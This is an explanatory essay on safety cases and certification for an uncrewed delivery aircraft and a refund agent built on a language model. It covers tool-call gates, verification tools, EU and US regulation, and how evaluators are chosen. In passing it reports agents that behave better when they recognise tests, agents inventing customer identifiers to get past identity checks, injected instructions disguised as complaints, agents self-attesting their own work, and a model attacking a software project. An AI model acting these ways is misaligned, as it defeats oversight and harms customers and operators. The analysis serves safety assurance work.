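Nobody knows how much safety cases improve safety, if at all. Habli and colleagues judge the evidence for this to be poor. The main study of effectiveness they found relied on published literature and interviews with practitioners, and other reports were little more than detailed anecdotes. Their conclusion carries some weight because they work at York, where researchers have promoted safety cases for decades.

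Accident records have not settled whether safety cases make industries safer. Leveson wrote that some industries with safety cases, such as offshore oil, had much higher accident rates. Wilkinson disputed this in a review of *The use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation*. Zotov (2021), in *Moving From SMS to Safety Case*, points out that the recurring major accidents in the North Sea stopped after safety cases became compulsory there. Neither comparison isolates the effect of safety cases, because offshore drilling is dangerous anyway, and rules, equipment and attitudes can all change after a disaster.

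A controlled experiment would be expensive, since a company would have to develop similar systems with and without safety cases. Habli and colleagues recommend studying how engineers use safety cases and comparing them with rival methods, such as detailed technical standards. Such a study could count the design changes each method led to and the hazards it missed that later appeared in service. Until somebody does this, the best reason to write a safety case for the delivery aircraft is that it can expose mistakes like the one about gliders, and a certifier should ask which mistakes it has exposed.

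### When something changes

Engineers have to revise the safety case when the system changes, but also when its surroundings change or researchers learn something new. They can keep the evidence whose assumptions still hold:

| Change | What the engineers can keep | What they must redo |
|---|---|---|
| The developers retrain the detector | The proof about the agent and the protocol check | The detector's data checks, verification and integration tests |
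| The supplier replaces the language model | The detection tests | The behavioural experiments |
| A gliding club opens near the route | The proof and the protocol check | The hazard log, the detection tests and the estimate of how often conflicts occur |
| The landing site changes its messages | The detection tests | The protocol check, and the proof if the agent's code changes |
| A new study shows that agents of this kind recognise the simulator | The proof, the protocol check and the detection tests | The behavioural experiments, in a more realistic setting |

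The new study affects the safety case even though the aircraft has not changed. The experiment's result of no unauthorised descents in 300 flights is still correct, but it no longer supports a claim about real flights.

These effects are hard to trace if nobody wrote the assumptions down. *A Systematic Approach to Safety Case Maintenance* compares the task to detective work and recommends GSN because its links show which claims depend on which evidence. The links help engineers find what to check, but someone still has to judge whether an old test remains valid.

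UL 4600 connects claims to safety performance indicators, which are measurements that can show a claim is no longer true. *A More Precise Definition for ANSI/UL 4600 Safety Performance Indicators (SPIs)* (2021) distinguishes lagging indicators, such as collisions, from leading ones, such as detections that a single sensor missed. For the delivery aircraft, the operator might investigate after five misses in 500 conflicts. If the true rate were 3 in 1,000, five or more misses would occur less than 2% of the time. But twelve aircraft flying eight hours a day would take about 17 months to encounter 500 conflicts. The operator could get an earlier warning by also counting how often the detector first reports an aircraft at less than 1,300 metres, just before the limit.

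Indicators cover only the problems that people thought to measure. Paterson and colleagues describe a new hazard that emerged after a system for diagnosing prostate cancer was deployed. The system could correctly identify cancer but mark too little of the affected tissue. A score for correct diagnoses would not have shown this, and the developers had to reassess the hazards they had originally identified.

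Hawkins advises organisations to consider temporary restrictions or a complete halt while they work out what a new defeater means. If gliders appeared in the radar record, the delivery company could keep its aircraft away from the gliding club's side of the route until the detector had passed its new tests.

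## Can agents built on language models be certified?

A safety case makes claims about one system in stated conditions. Both the system and the conditions are harder to define for an agent built on a language model. Suppose the delivery company also uses such an agent to answer customers who write about late or broken parcels. The agent can look up orders and pay refunds, and the company wants an independent body to certify it for that job.

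### Four premises

A sceptic can argue that certification is possible only if:

1. somebody has fixed the requirements in advance;
2. the system works in a bounded environment;
3. the approved version stays the same;
4. tests predict how the system will behave in use.

A language-model agent seems to meet none of these conditions. Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026) make a milder version of the argument in *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems*. They explain that classical safety cases relied on exact specifications, whereas developers discover what a large model can do only after training it. They conclude that safety cases have to change, not that they are impossible to write.

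The company wants its agent to treat customers fairly, which nobody can write as a formula. Language models also translate requirements unreliably. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* cites a test in which GPT-4o turned task descriptions into a formal planning language. Its translations were grammatical 96.1% of the time but had the right meaning only 24.8% of the time, and the best specially trained model got the meaning right 34.2% of the time. Newer models may do better, but a checking program would still accept a grammatical translation with the wrong meaning.

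However, many of the most important requirements concern actions, which are easier to specify than good conversation. *Formalizing the Safety, Security, and Functional Properties of Agentic AI Systems* (Allegrini, Shreekumar and Celik, 2025) defines 30 temporal-logic properties for systems in which one agent delegates work to others. In its example of a financial planner, a safety property forbids one agent from investing before another has calculated the risk. Engineers can set such a rule before they choose a model, although it does not ensure that the investment is wise.

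The second premise looks worse for the agent, because a customer can type anything, including instructions disguised as a complaint. But the company can limit what the agent is able to do. If its only tools look up orders, check identities and request refunds, no message can make it delete the customer database, though the agent can still write anything to a customer.

On the third premise, Lee and colleagues point out that companies often depend on models that a supplier may change without notice. A company could avoid this by running a model on its own computers or paying for a fixed version, but its tools could still change. In *ProbeID* (2026), agents used substitute tool servers that returned altered values, and the researchers identified the differences by repeating each call on the genuine server. The substitutes corrupted 93 of 1,476 calls and affected 15 of 16 tasks, yet the benchmark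 scored every task as a success. A program that first sent each tool up to 512 test questions reduced the corruption to 20 of 1,159 calls and nine tasks. It missed changes in two tools because its questions did not trigger the altered behaviour.

The fourth premise is the hardest to answer. Agents can vary from run to run and may behave better when they recognise a test, and the scoring can be wrong. *Veritas* (2026) examined the scoring program of τ²-bench, a successor to the airline benchmark. On 89 tasks, the program rejected every flawed run the researchers had prepared, but on 33 others it accepted at least one flawed run that was nearly right. The company could instead replay past customer requests and have people grade the results. That would predict the agent's behaviour fairly well as long as customers kept asking for similar things, but fraudsters who found a weakness would change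 their requests to exploit it.

Another reply is that authorities already license people, who don't meet these conditions either. Nobody can fully specify a doctor's behaviour, and doctors change after their exams. Dykstra (2026), in *Accountable partial understanding*, explains that the comparison is weaker than it looks because an employer can question and punish a person, reviewers can keep up with a person's work, and people often admit when they are unsure. Outsiders can manipulate staff too, but steering an agent often takes less effort, and anyone who can influence its inputs can try. The comparison therefore supports certification only if somebody builds substitutes for these safeguards.

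The four premises make a good argument against certifying a general-purpose assistant that can use any tool for anyone. They are weaker against the refund agent, whose owner can restrict its tools and keep its payment rules and model fixed. To rely less on the fourth premise, engineers can use ordinary software to guarantee that certain actions are impossible, and run tests to estimate how often the model makes the remaining mistakes. They would combine guarantees and measurement in the same way for the delivery aircraft's landings.

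### A gate in front of the refunds

Suppose the company decides that the agent may pay a refund only after an identity check, and that no customer may receive more than €100 in 30 days. As a rule on tool calls, this is

□(*refund*(*c*, *a*) → (*verified*(*c*) ∧ *paid*(*c*) + *a* ≤ 100))

where *c* is the customer, *a* is the amount in euros and *paid*(*c*) is what the customer has already received in the past 30 days. A limit on single payments would not be enough, because the agent could then pay €300 in four instalments of €75.

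A small program, the gate, enforces the rule:

1. The model proposes a call, such as "refund €60 to customer 4417".
2. The gate holds the call and asks the identity service whether customer 4417 has passed the check in this conversation.
3. It looks up the customer's total for the past 30 days and adds €60.
4. If the customer has passed the check and the new total is within the limit, the gate records the total and orders the payment. Otherwise it refuses and gives the reason.

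The gate has to check and update the total as one indivisible operation. Otherwise, if the same customer has two conversations at once, the gate could check both payments against the old total and approve both.

Each customer's total starts at zero, the gate adds a payment only if the result is at most €100, and the passage of time can only reduce the total, so the total never exceeds €100. This proof holds whatever the model proposes, even if an attacker controls it, so the company can replace the model without redoing the proof. The proof assumes that the payment system accepts refund orders only from the gate, that the identity service is right and that the gate's own code is correct.

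The gate can enforce only safety properties. For example, it can stop a bad payment, but it cannot make the agent issue a refund that a customer deserves.

The agent can also cause harm without breaking the rule. Suppose a customer writes that an electric blanket smells of burning. The agent checks the customer's identity, refunds €40 and says that the blanket is fine to use. The gate correctly allows the payment, and that night the blanket catches fire. The company could pass every message that mentions burning to a person, but this would miss the next customer, who might write only that the blanket has "gone brown at one end".

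The company therefore has to measure the model as well. Suppose people grade the agent's decisions on 1,000 past requests and find 20 wrongful refunds. The 95% interval for the error rate is about 1.2% to 3.1%. With 10,000 requests a month, wrongful refunds could plausibly cost up to

10,000 × 0.031 × €100 = €31,000 a month.

The 3.1% comes from the test, and the €100 cap comes from the gate, without which a single mistake could cost any amount. No similar cap applies to the harm from bad advice about the blanket, so the company would need to test the agent's safety advice separately, with a much stricter limit on mistakes.

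### After a refusal

An agent whose action is refused may try something else. In *The Verifier Tax*, Sah, Sah and colleagues (2026) studied this in 2,970 runs of airline and shop tasks with two small open models. In the strictest arrangement, the same model proposed each action and then checked it against the rules, using different instructions for the check. It had to revise any action that failed.

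The checker intervened in up to 94% of runs, but in most settings the agents completed fewer than 5% of tasks correctly without breaking a rule. (The paper's abstract and the survey describe the 94% as a share of unsafe actions, but the researchers define the measure as a share of runs.) At most 21% of the runs with an intervention succeeded. Checking also made the agents process 2.0 to 2.8 times as much text. Many violations occurred because the models invented customer identifiers to get past the identity check.

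These results do not undermine the guarantee a gate provides. The checker in this study was not a gate, because after three attempts at an action, the last proposal went ahead even if the checker had rejected it. A program that looked up each identifier in the identity service's records would have stopped the invented ones, and Sah and colleagues recommend a strict check of this kind. The study does show that refusing bad actions doesn't make an agent find good ones. A company that measured only blocked calls could fail to notice that its very safe agent helped almost nobody.

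How much blocking forbidden tool calls reduces task completion may depend on what happens after the refusal. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* describes Agent-C, a system that makes the model generate a permitted tool call in place of a forbidden one. With GPT-5, compliance rose from 83.7% to 100% and the task completion score from 66.1% to 70.6%. Nobody has repeated the exact experiment by Sah and colleagues, and the models they used were much weaker than current ones, so the 5% figure is a poor guide to how a new agent would perform.

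### Workflow graphs, runtime rules and early warnings

Engineers can also look for problems before the agent runs, or try to predict them during a run. Xavier, Jolly and colleagues (2026), in *Agentproof*, check the workflow graph, a map of the steps an agent may take and the order it may take them in. *AgentSpec* (2025) provides a language for rules that a program enforces at runtime, much as the refund gate does. *ProbGuard* (2025) learns from traces of past runs and warns when a violation is becoming likely. The survey reports results for all three:

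| | Workflow graphs (Agentproof) | Runtime rules (AgentSpec) | Early warnings (ProbGuard) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input | The workflow's code, and policies on the order of steps | Rules, and each action as the agent proposes it | Traces of past runs, and a definition of unsafe states |
| Guarantee | No path through the graph breaks a checked policy | No action that a rule correctly identifies goes ahead | A statistical limit on the error in the learned model |
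| Main gap | What the language model writes, and steps added during a run | Harm from a series of permitted actions | Situations that the traces do not represent |
| Reported results | Structural defects in 27% of 18 workflows, and no required human approval in 55% | Over 90% of unsafe code executions prevented; all hazardous actions by household agents stopped | Warnings up to 15.84 seconds before a driving violation without false alarms; 65.37% less unsafe behaviour by household agents |

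Suppose refunds above €100 need a person's approval. Agentproof can check this by deleting every human-approval step from the workflow graph and searching for a route to the large-refund tool. If it finds one, perhaps because a developer added a shortcut for regular customers, it reports the path. The faulty workflow would pass Agentproof's simpler check, which only looks for a human-approval step anywhere in the graph. The search takes less than a second for graphs of up to 5,000 steps. But Xavier and colleagues built the 18 test workflows themselves, so their results do not show how common such defects are in real products. Many agents also plan their steps as they go, which leaves no complete graph to check in advance.

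An AgentSpec rule has three parts: an event that triggers it, a condition to check and a response. For the refund agent, the event could be a refund request, the condition could be a total above €100, and the response could be to ask a person for confirmation. The survey reports that each rule takes milliseconds to check. The results are better for household agents than for agents that write code, perhaps because code can do the same damage in many ways and a rule has to cover each of them.

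ProbGuard sorts the situations in an agent's traces into a limited number of states and estimates how often each leads to another. In the refund agent's records, a failed identity check might lead to an argument with the customer 40% of the time, and an argument might lead to an attempted refund without a check 25% of the time. The risk of reaching such an attempt by that route after a failed check is 0.4 × 0.25 = 10%. If the company had set the alarm at 8%, a person would take over before the argument began. The estimates describe the agent that produced the traces, so a new model would need new estimates, but the refund gate would work unchanged.

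The survey rates the evidence for all three approaches at its lowest level of certainty, which means further studies are likely to produce substantially different figures. It also found no method that was sound, complete, scalable and faithful to the meaning of the requirements without making the agent less useful. The methods complement one another, and the survey suggests combining early warnings with strict blocking of the most serious violations.

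### Safety cases for models and agents

Lee and colleagues set out to give safety cases for AI a common structure. They distinguish three types of claim (assertions, constraints and claims about capability), five types of argument and seven families of evidence, from formal methods to data from operation. The types can overlap. A safety case for the refund agent might use all five types of argument:

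| Claim | Type of argument | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| No customer receives more than €100 in 30 days | Demonstrative | The proof about the gate |
| Wrongful refunds are no more common than when staff decided | Comparative | People grade decisions by both, without knowing who made them |
| The agent cannot pay anyone except through the gate | Causal | A review of who holds the payment passwords, and attempts to get round the gate |
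| The remaining losses are acceptable | Risk-based | The measured error rate and the €100 limit |
| Customers who write poor English get the same decisions | Normative | Pairs of requests that differ only in their language |

The comparative argument is common for AI because there is often no agreed right answer to test against. Lee and colleagues note that it is weaker than a classical argument, since many of the baseline systems and people never went through certification. The errors may also differ in kind. An agent that wrongly paid 3% of requests would look better than staff who wrongly paid 4%, but each member of staff makes different mistakes, while a customer who finds a sentence that fools the agent can share it with thousands of others.

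Lee and colleagues also propose software that would update the safety case automatically after every design change or test. This would help with systems that change every month, but it could worsen the problem of agents producing the evidence used to approve their own work. Dykstra describes a coding agent that writes a repair, writes the tests for it, summarises the results and declares them sufficient. He calls this "a polished form of self-attestation". The refund agent would do something similar if it wrote the conversation summaries that auditors used to judge its decisions. In the blanket case, its summary might read "customer dissatisfied with product, refunded".

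Dykstra proposes separating the evidence from the agent that benefits from it. The company could keep the original messages where the agent cannot alter them, test the agent on requests it had no part in writing, and hire outsiders to look for failures. A second language model adds little independence if it has the same instructions, data and tools as the first. Sah and colleagues' experiment had this weakness, because the same model proposed and checked the actions. The researchers sensibly relied on a fixed program to label violations, but they cross-checked the labels with one of the two language models they were testing.

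Evidence can also lapse without anyone noticing. Dykstra suggests making a deliberate change, such as altering a tool's permissions, and timing how long the organisation takes to recognise which claims no longer hold. If the delivery company took nine days to notice that its supplier had changed the model, the agent would have handled about 3,000 requests in that time without valid test results. Dykstra offers this as a design principle and has not tested whether it prevents failures, but the measurement takes little effort and a certifier could ask for it.

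### The law and the standards now

The EU's AI Act covers many such agents, but its strictest duties have not yet begun. They apply to "high-risk" systems, which include AI for hiring, credit assessment and critical infrastructure. The refund agent would probably not be one. An agent that decided which customers could pay in instalments might be, because that resembles a credit assessment. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* gives these dates:

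| Date | Rules that start to apply |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | Bans on certain practices |
| 2 August 2025 | Duties of companies that provide general-purpose models |
| 2 August 2026 | Transparency duties, such as telling people that they are dealing with an AI system |
| 2 December 2027 | Duties for high-risk uses listed in the Act's Annex III, such as hiring and credit assessment |
| 2 August 2028 | Duties for high-risk AI in products that other EU safety laws cover |

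The duties for the listed uses were due to apply on 2 August 2026. According to the National Law Review, the amendment that postponed them entered into force on 27 July, six days before the deadline. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) gives late technical standards as one reason for the change, along with delays in setting up national bodies to oversee and assess the systems.

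The amendment also narrows the term "safety component", which helps determine whether AI in a product counts as high-risk. Under its recitals, the provider determines the system's intended purpose, and a system meant solely for user assistance, efficiency or automation has no safety function. An assessor should therefore compare the stated purpose with what the agent does. Under *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, Articles 2 and 3*, the high-risk requirements for machinery will move into the machinery law. The delivery aircraft comes under aviation law, for which EASA is writing its own AI rules.

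A company can demonstrate compliance with the Act by following a harmonised standard. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the European standards bodies first publish a standard. The Commission then checks it against the Act and, if satisfied, cites it in the EU's Official Journal. Authorities must then presume that a company following the standard meets the legal requirements the standard covers.

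The first of these standards that the Commission cited was EN 18286, on quality management. Digital Policy Alert's *Harmonised standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes* gives 14 October 2026 as the date the citation took effect. The committee responsible had 35 more standards in development, according to Portail Qualité, a Luxembourg government site. One of them, on cybersecurity, was still a draft in mid-2026, with publication planned for January 2027 (iTeh Standards, *prEN 18282*). Providers can therefore follow a standard for organising their work, but there isn't yet one for how secure the resulting agent must be.

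In the United States, work on standards for agents is at an earlier stage. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which develops standards but does not approve products, launched an AI Agent Standards Initiative in February 2026. ANSI's *NIST Launches AI Agent Standards Initiative* (2026) lists its three parts: industry-led standards, openly developed protocols, and research on agent security and identity. The law firm Pillsbury reported that NIST had also asked for comments by 9 March on securing agents and by 2 April on a paper about agent identity. The identity work matters for the refund agent because a payment system has to know whether an order comes from the gate. None of these steps created a certificate for the refund agent.

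### What a certificate would cover

People who say that an AI product "is certified" may mean very different things:

| Object of the certificate | What the assessor examines | What it could establish for the refund agent | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Management system | The company's procedures and records | The company investigates complaints and tests each new version | Whether the agent works |
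| Model | One version of the language model, under stated tests | The model followed planted instructions in 2% of attacks | What it does with this company's tools and customers |
| Deployed use | The model, its instructions, the tools, the gate and the people who supervise it | The agent is acceptable for refunds of up to €100 in this shop | Any other use, or the same use after a significant change |

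EN 18286 sets requirements for an organisation's management system. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) announced that the standard "changes everything", but an organisation with excellent procedures can still have a faulty gate. Good procedures make it more likely that somebody will find the fault. Aviation certifiers also rely on process evidence, but they examine the aircraft as well.

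A certificate for a model would save the many companies that build on it from repeating the same tests. They would still need to do their own assessment because, as with flight software, the consequences of a mistake depend on what the model is connected to. A model that follows planted instructions in 2% of attacks might be acceptable with a €100 spending limit but unacceptable with access to the company's bank account.

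A certifier can approve the refund agent only for its deployed use, because nothing broader is specific enough to judge. The certificate would have to name the model version, the instructions, the tools, the refund limit and the types of request that the tests covered. If the supplier replaced the model, the proof about the gate would still hold, and the company would repeat the measurements. If the company raised the limit to €5,000, the measured error rate would still hold, at least until the larger sums attracted more fraud. But at that rate, wrongful refunds could cost €1.55 million a month instead of €31,000, and the certifier might reasonably refuse to approve the same agent.

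## Who does the research, writes the standards and makes the assessments?

An aviation authority has the legal power to approve or refuse a company's delivery aircraft, but no equivalent authority exists for a refund agent. Many organisations could study the agent, test it or write rules for it, but most could not stop it from running.

| Institution | What it produces | Who pays | Who can act on the results |
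|---|---|---|---|
| Regulators, such as the FAA and EASA | Rules, approvals and refusals | Taxpayers and, at EASA, applicants' fees | The regulator, which can ground an aircraft |
| Standards committees, such as the one writing ED-324 | Agreed ways to show compliance | Mostly the members' employers | Regulators that choose to recognise the standard |
| Testing and inspection bodies | Test reports and certificates | Usually the manufacturer | The approval authority or the customer |
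| Developers' safety teams | Hazard logs, tests and safety cases | The developer | Managers who can delay a release, and the regulator |
| University groups | Papers, tools and guidance | Research councils, charities and companies | Anyone who chooses to |
| Government AI institutes, such as AISI | Tests of models, and research on them | Taxpayers | Developers and ministers |

AISI discovered that Mythos 5 had attacked a real software project, but only Anthropic could change the model. AISI's American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, has a weaker legal footing than a regulator because Congress has not written it into law. In June, Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reported that a House committee had approved a bill that would do so and authorise funding for the centre.

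Private assessment is also growing. *Assuring a responsible future for AI*, a report by the UK's technology ministry (DSIT), forecasts that the British market for AI assurance could exceed £6.5 billion by 2035 if the government and industry act. The ministry wants this industry to grow, so the figure is partly an ambition.

### The university groups

University of York's *The Assuring Autonomy International Programme* describes a £12 million programme that ran from 2018 to 2023 and funded 26 demonstration projects. York followed it with a £10 million Centre for Assuring Autonomy, announced in *£10 million pound Centre dedicated to safety assurance of AI and autonomy* (2024). Lloyd's Register Foundation's *Centre for Assuring Autonomy* lists a £13.9 million grant for 2017 to 2028, which overlaps with both sums. The foundation is a charity that owns Lloyd's Register, a company that inspects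 and certifies ships, so York's main funder has an interest in demand for assurance. York publishes its guidance, including AMLAS, for free, so outsiders can check whether it favours anyone.

In January 2025, the centre demonstrated to regulators its safety assurance work for a robotic arm that helps dismantle nuclear sites. That April, according to the University of York's *Centre for Assuring Autonomy*, it received funding to study how the most advanced AI models could be used safely in fully autonomous cars.

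The proofs about uncrewed aircraft's decisions came largely from the University of Liverpool. The university's *Verification & Validation* still lists evidence for certification and standards among its research group's aims. Michael Fisher and Louise Dennis, who led much of the work on verifying agents, have moved to Manchester. The Royal Academy of Engineering and the British government research funder UKRI have supported their research. *Evolution of the IEEE P7009 Standard* describes how researchers from Manchester and elsewhere helped to draft a standard on designing autonomous systems that fail safely. The engineering association IEEE published the standard in 2024.

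UKRI also ran a £33 million programme called Trustworthy Autonomous Systems, which began in 2020 and has since ended. One project involving York received more than £3 million to improve how autonomous systems reason about technical and social rules. The programme's researchers can continue under other grants, but a grant of about four years is poorly suited to maintaining a verification tool for an aircraft that may fly for thirty years.

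### The IEEE roadmap

IEEE's technical committee on the verification of autonomous systems connects researchers with industry. Its membership grew from 200 in December 2020 to 544 in September 2022, and its monthly online seminars drew between 20 and 80 people, according to IEEE Robotics and Automation Society's *Verification of Autonomous Systems*. At the January 2021 seminar, Michael Winikoff presented the certification framework he had written with Fisher and others.

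In 2024 a working group of the committee published a research roadmap, Leahy, Asgari and colleagues' *Grand Challenges in the Verification of Autonomous Systems*. It makes five groups of recommendations:

| Area | What the roadmap asks for | What it could mean for the delivery aircraft |
|---|---|---|
| Requirements | Ways to turn legal, ethical and social expectations into specifications | Define "considerate" flying over a school |
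| Semantics | Ways to connect proofs about sensing, deciding and acting | Link the detector's miss rate to the agent's decision and the turn that follows |
| Operating envelopes | Ways to notice unexpected conditions and choose a safe response | Decide whether to land or fly home when the motor weakens |
| New techniques | Methods for checking planners, fault diagnosis and the models they use | Measure how thoroughly tests have covered the aircraft's model of the wind |
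| Wider audiences | Assurance arguments suited to different readers | Explain the same evidence to a regulator and to a resident |

The recommendation on operating envelopes raises a particularly difficult problem. If the delivery aircraft's flight no longer matches its model, the aircraft may have left the conditions its designers intended, or it may still be within them and the model may have described them badly. Flying home could be right in one case and dangerous in the other. Leahy and colleagues also suggest that a system might one day repeat its own verification after a change, though somebody would then have to verify the component that does this.

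The roadmap orders its goals from near to distant but gives no dates, because progress will vary between industries. It deliberately leaves out validation, evidence collection and certification, so engineers could achieve everything in it and still not know which results a certifier would accept. People from universities, Renault, Thales, NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory and the US Naval Research Laboratory wrote it, and none of them worked at a certification authority.

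Some later work addresses this gap. Redfield, Mullins and colleagues reported in *Verification of Autonomous Systems* (June 2026) that P2817, an IEEE guide to verification, was nearing completion after six years. IEEE says its scope includes evidence for licensing and certification. The guide is advisory, so regulators would still have to decide how much weight to give it.

The committee also supported a new conference on engineering reliable autonomous systems in May 2025, according to the *Foreword to the Proceedings of the 2025 IEEE International Conference*. Regulators were included in a separate, invitation-only meeting that year, IEEE ITSS's *2nd International Symposium on the Verification of Autonomous Mobile Systems* (2025). Several of the roadmap's authors then organised a workshop for autumn 2026, described in *AI and the verification of autonomous systems* (Leahy, Olszewska and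 colleagues, 2026). Its subjects included how to verify planners built on language models and when a system without AI might be preferable because it is easier to verify. Because the roadmap has no dates or measurable targets, it is hard to say how much of it researchers have achieved.

### From a 1969 paper to an airliner

Program proof shows how long a research result can take to become certification evidence. In 1969 the computer scientist Tony Hoare published a way to reason about programs using statements of the form

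{*P*} *program* {*R*}

This means that if *P* is true before the program runs, *R* is true when it finishes. For example, {*x* ≥ 0} *x* := *x* + 1 {*x* ≥ 1} is correct, because adding one to a number that is at least zero gives a number that is at least one.

| Step | When | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Paper | 1969 | Hoare published the method |
| Industrial tool | 1990s | The French atomic energy commission developed Caveat, a tool for proving such statements about programs in the language C |
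| Use on a product | From 2001 | Airbus brought formal verification into its software development, and used Caveat in place of some tests of individual functions on the A380 |
| Approval of the product | December 2006 | European and American authorities certified the A380 |
| Common standard | December 2011 | RTCA published DO-333, which explains how proofs can meet objectives in DO-178C |
| General recognition | July 2013 | The FAA recognised DO-178C and its supplements as an acceptable means of compliance |

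The whole process took 44 years. Much of the early delay occurred because computers and proof tools were too weak for industrial programs. But almost seven years passed between the A380's approval and the FAA's recognition of the new standards. Until then, a manufacturer could use proofs only if it persuaded the authority that its particular approach was good enough.

The Liverpool studies of uncrewed aircraft have had less effect on certification. Webster and colleagues published their first results in 2011 and called the later ones "certification evidence", but no aviation authority appears to have approved an aircraft on the basis of a proof from their tool, AJPF. Airbus already wrote its flight software in C and had to test every function, so proofs could replace testing it was paying for. AJPF checks agents written in specialised languages that aircraft manufacturers rarely use, so few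 companies have a reason to pay for the tool's qualification.

Researchers can shorten the process by joining standards committees, but the committees are slow too, and a language model can go out of use before they finish a standard for testing it. IEEE authorised work on a standard for the transparency of autonomous systems in December 2016, approved it five years later and published it in March 2022 (IEEE, 2022). ED-324 has also missed its earlier target date.

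### A new result or a repeatable one

Universities reward researchers for findings that are new and apply widely, while certifiers need to know about one product and need the same test to give the same result next year.

Suppose a university group discovers that aircraft detectors often miss gliders against a low sun. The group can publish this after testing five detectors, preferably with an explanation that would apply to other detectors. The delivery aircraft's certifier would need the tests repeated on its own detector, with traceable records. Someone also has to sign the report and take responsibility for it if the aircraft hits a glider. The group would learn little new from this work, and a doctoral student who spent a year on it might have nothing to publish.

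Researchers also gain by releasing improved tools, but an applicant may need to keep an old version working for decades so that engineers can repeat an analysis. A certifier may therefore have good reason to reject a promising method. But the certifier is biased too, because the public is much more likely to blame an authority for approving a dangerous aircraft than for delaying a safe one.

York's demonstration projects are one way to pay for the work in between. Another is for a company to bring researchers a problem it already has. In 2024, NATS, which runs much of Britain's air traffic control, began a project with York on assuring automated tools that help controllers make decisions. Such projects give researchers realistic data, but the company may decide how much of it they can publish.

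### Approval before sale or recall afterwards

Regulators also differ in when they examine the evidence. In Europe, a carmaker needs type approval before it can sell a new model. The carmaker applies to a national authority of its choice, as Tesla did with the Dutch RDW, and a designated technical service carries out or witnesses the tests at the carmaker's expense.

In the United States, the manufacturer certifies that a vehicle meets the federal safety standards. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) doesn't approve cars before they go on sale. It buys some cars from dealers to test, investigates defects and can order recalls.

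| | European type approval | US self-certification |
|---|---|---|
| Who decides before sale | A national authority | The manufacturer |
| Who pays for the official tests | The manufacturer | The government |
| Main risk | An assessor overlooks a fault to keep a customer, or lacks the expertise to find it | The public discovers the fault first |
| Main strength | The authority can demand changes before anyone gets hurt | The government chooses which cars to test, without asking the manufacturer |

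A dangerous fault is cheaper to fix before sale, but self-certification lets a manufacturer introduce a new system without waiting for the authority to learn how to assess it. The American approach is also weak for driverless cars because the federal standards mostly cover equipment such as brakes and airbags. A manufacturer can therefore truthfully certify a car without showing that its software drives well. States fill part of this gap by requiring permits.

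Approval before sale does not prevent deception. Volkswagen sold diesel cars with software that recognised an official emissions test and reduced pollution during the test. European authorities and the US Environmental Protection Agency had both approved the cars' emissions before sale. The EU later gave the European Commission power to check cars already on sale and to fine manufacturers up to €30,000 per vehicle.

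### What outsiders can see

Researchers at West Virginia University helped expose Volkswagen by driving two of its models on ordinary roads with measuring equipment on board. In 2014 they reported that one emitted 15 to 35 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides. They did not need Volkswagen's help, because anyone could obtain the cars.

Few outsiders could do the same with a driverless taxi. They can ride in one, but they cannot buy it, replay a difficult encounter or read its full safety case, which the developer usually keeps confidential. The developer has some good reasons for this, since a safety case may contain trade secrets, and one for the refund agent could show fraudsters which requests fool it. But secrecy also hides mistakes. Someone who reads only a summary of the delivery aircraft's safety case would see that monitoring supports the detection tests, but might never learn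 that both depend on aircraft broadcasting their positions.

Regulators can have this problem too. In San Francisco in October 2023, another car threw a pedestrian into the path of a driverless Cruise car, which hit her and then dragged her about six metres. Cruise's first reports to NHTSA left out the dragging, and the company later agreed to pay a $1.5 million penalty. NHTSA had the power to demand the reports, but it could not initially tell that they were incomplete.

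An assessor inside the company can see much more, but usually depends on the developer for payment. Even without dishonesty, this can distort the results if developers choose among assessors. Suppose each of three assessors has an independent 20% chance of wrongly approving an unsafe system. A developer that hires one has a 20% chance of approval. If it can hire all three and publish only a favourable report, the chance is

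1 − 0.8³ = 49%.

Requiring developers to register every assessment before it begins would make this much harder. Assessors need to be competent as well as independent. The Nimrod's safety case had an independent adviser and still missed the fatal hazards.

### The dispute over licensing evaluators

In 2026 a debate began in the United States over who should be allowed to assess the most powerful AI models. On 23 July, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the FRONTIER Act, which would require the largest developers to hire an independent verification organisation licensed by the Commerce Department. The House referred the bill to two committees the same day (LegiScan, *FRONTIER Act*, 2026).

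On 16 October, Politico published a draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. It also required independent evaluation, but without licences. The proposals compare as follows, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, and Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*:

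| | FRONTIER Act | Anthropic's draft |
|---|---|---|
| Who may evaluate | Organisations with a Commerce licence | Organisations that register with Commerce and certify themselves |
| Payment | The developer hires the verifier | The developer may pay, if the amount does not depend on the result |
| Imminent catastrophic risk | The verifier tells Commerce within 72 hours | The evaluator tells Commerce within 72 hours |
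| Blocking a model | Commerce issues an order, which the developer can challenge | Commerce must persuade a federal court |
| Stricter rules for evaluators | Commerce can write them | Congress must pass a new law |

Charlie Bullock of the research organisation LawAI objected that, without licences, auditors would compete to offer "the least bothersome audits available at the lowest possible price point". Hashim added that the draft would override many state laws and prevent Commerce from ever setting standards for evaluators, but he credited it with better provisions than FRONTIER on company security and on models that escape containment. In *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (2026), Mowshowitz pointed out that an evaluator chosen by the developer might be the government's only source of information from inside the company.

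Anthropic told Politico, TechSpot's source, that the draft contained "sensible policies we believe Congress should act on". Its head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, said the draft did not include everything the company wanted. He defended the role of the courts, saying that the power to halt a model is substantial and open to abuse, but accepted that the standard of proof must not be so high that nobody can use that power. Licensing could also be open to abuse, since a hostile administration might withdraw a licence from an evaluator whose findings it disliked.

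Cimino also called the wording on state laws "not precise enough" and promised to revise it to make clearer that states would keep an important role in setting standards for evaluators. If Anthropic does this, its bill could leave states more freedom over those standards than FRONTIER, which would stop states from imposing new auditing duties on developers. Anthropic's bill would then not provide the single national minimum that the critics want.

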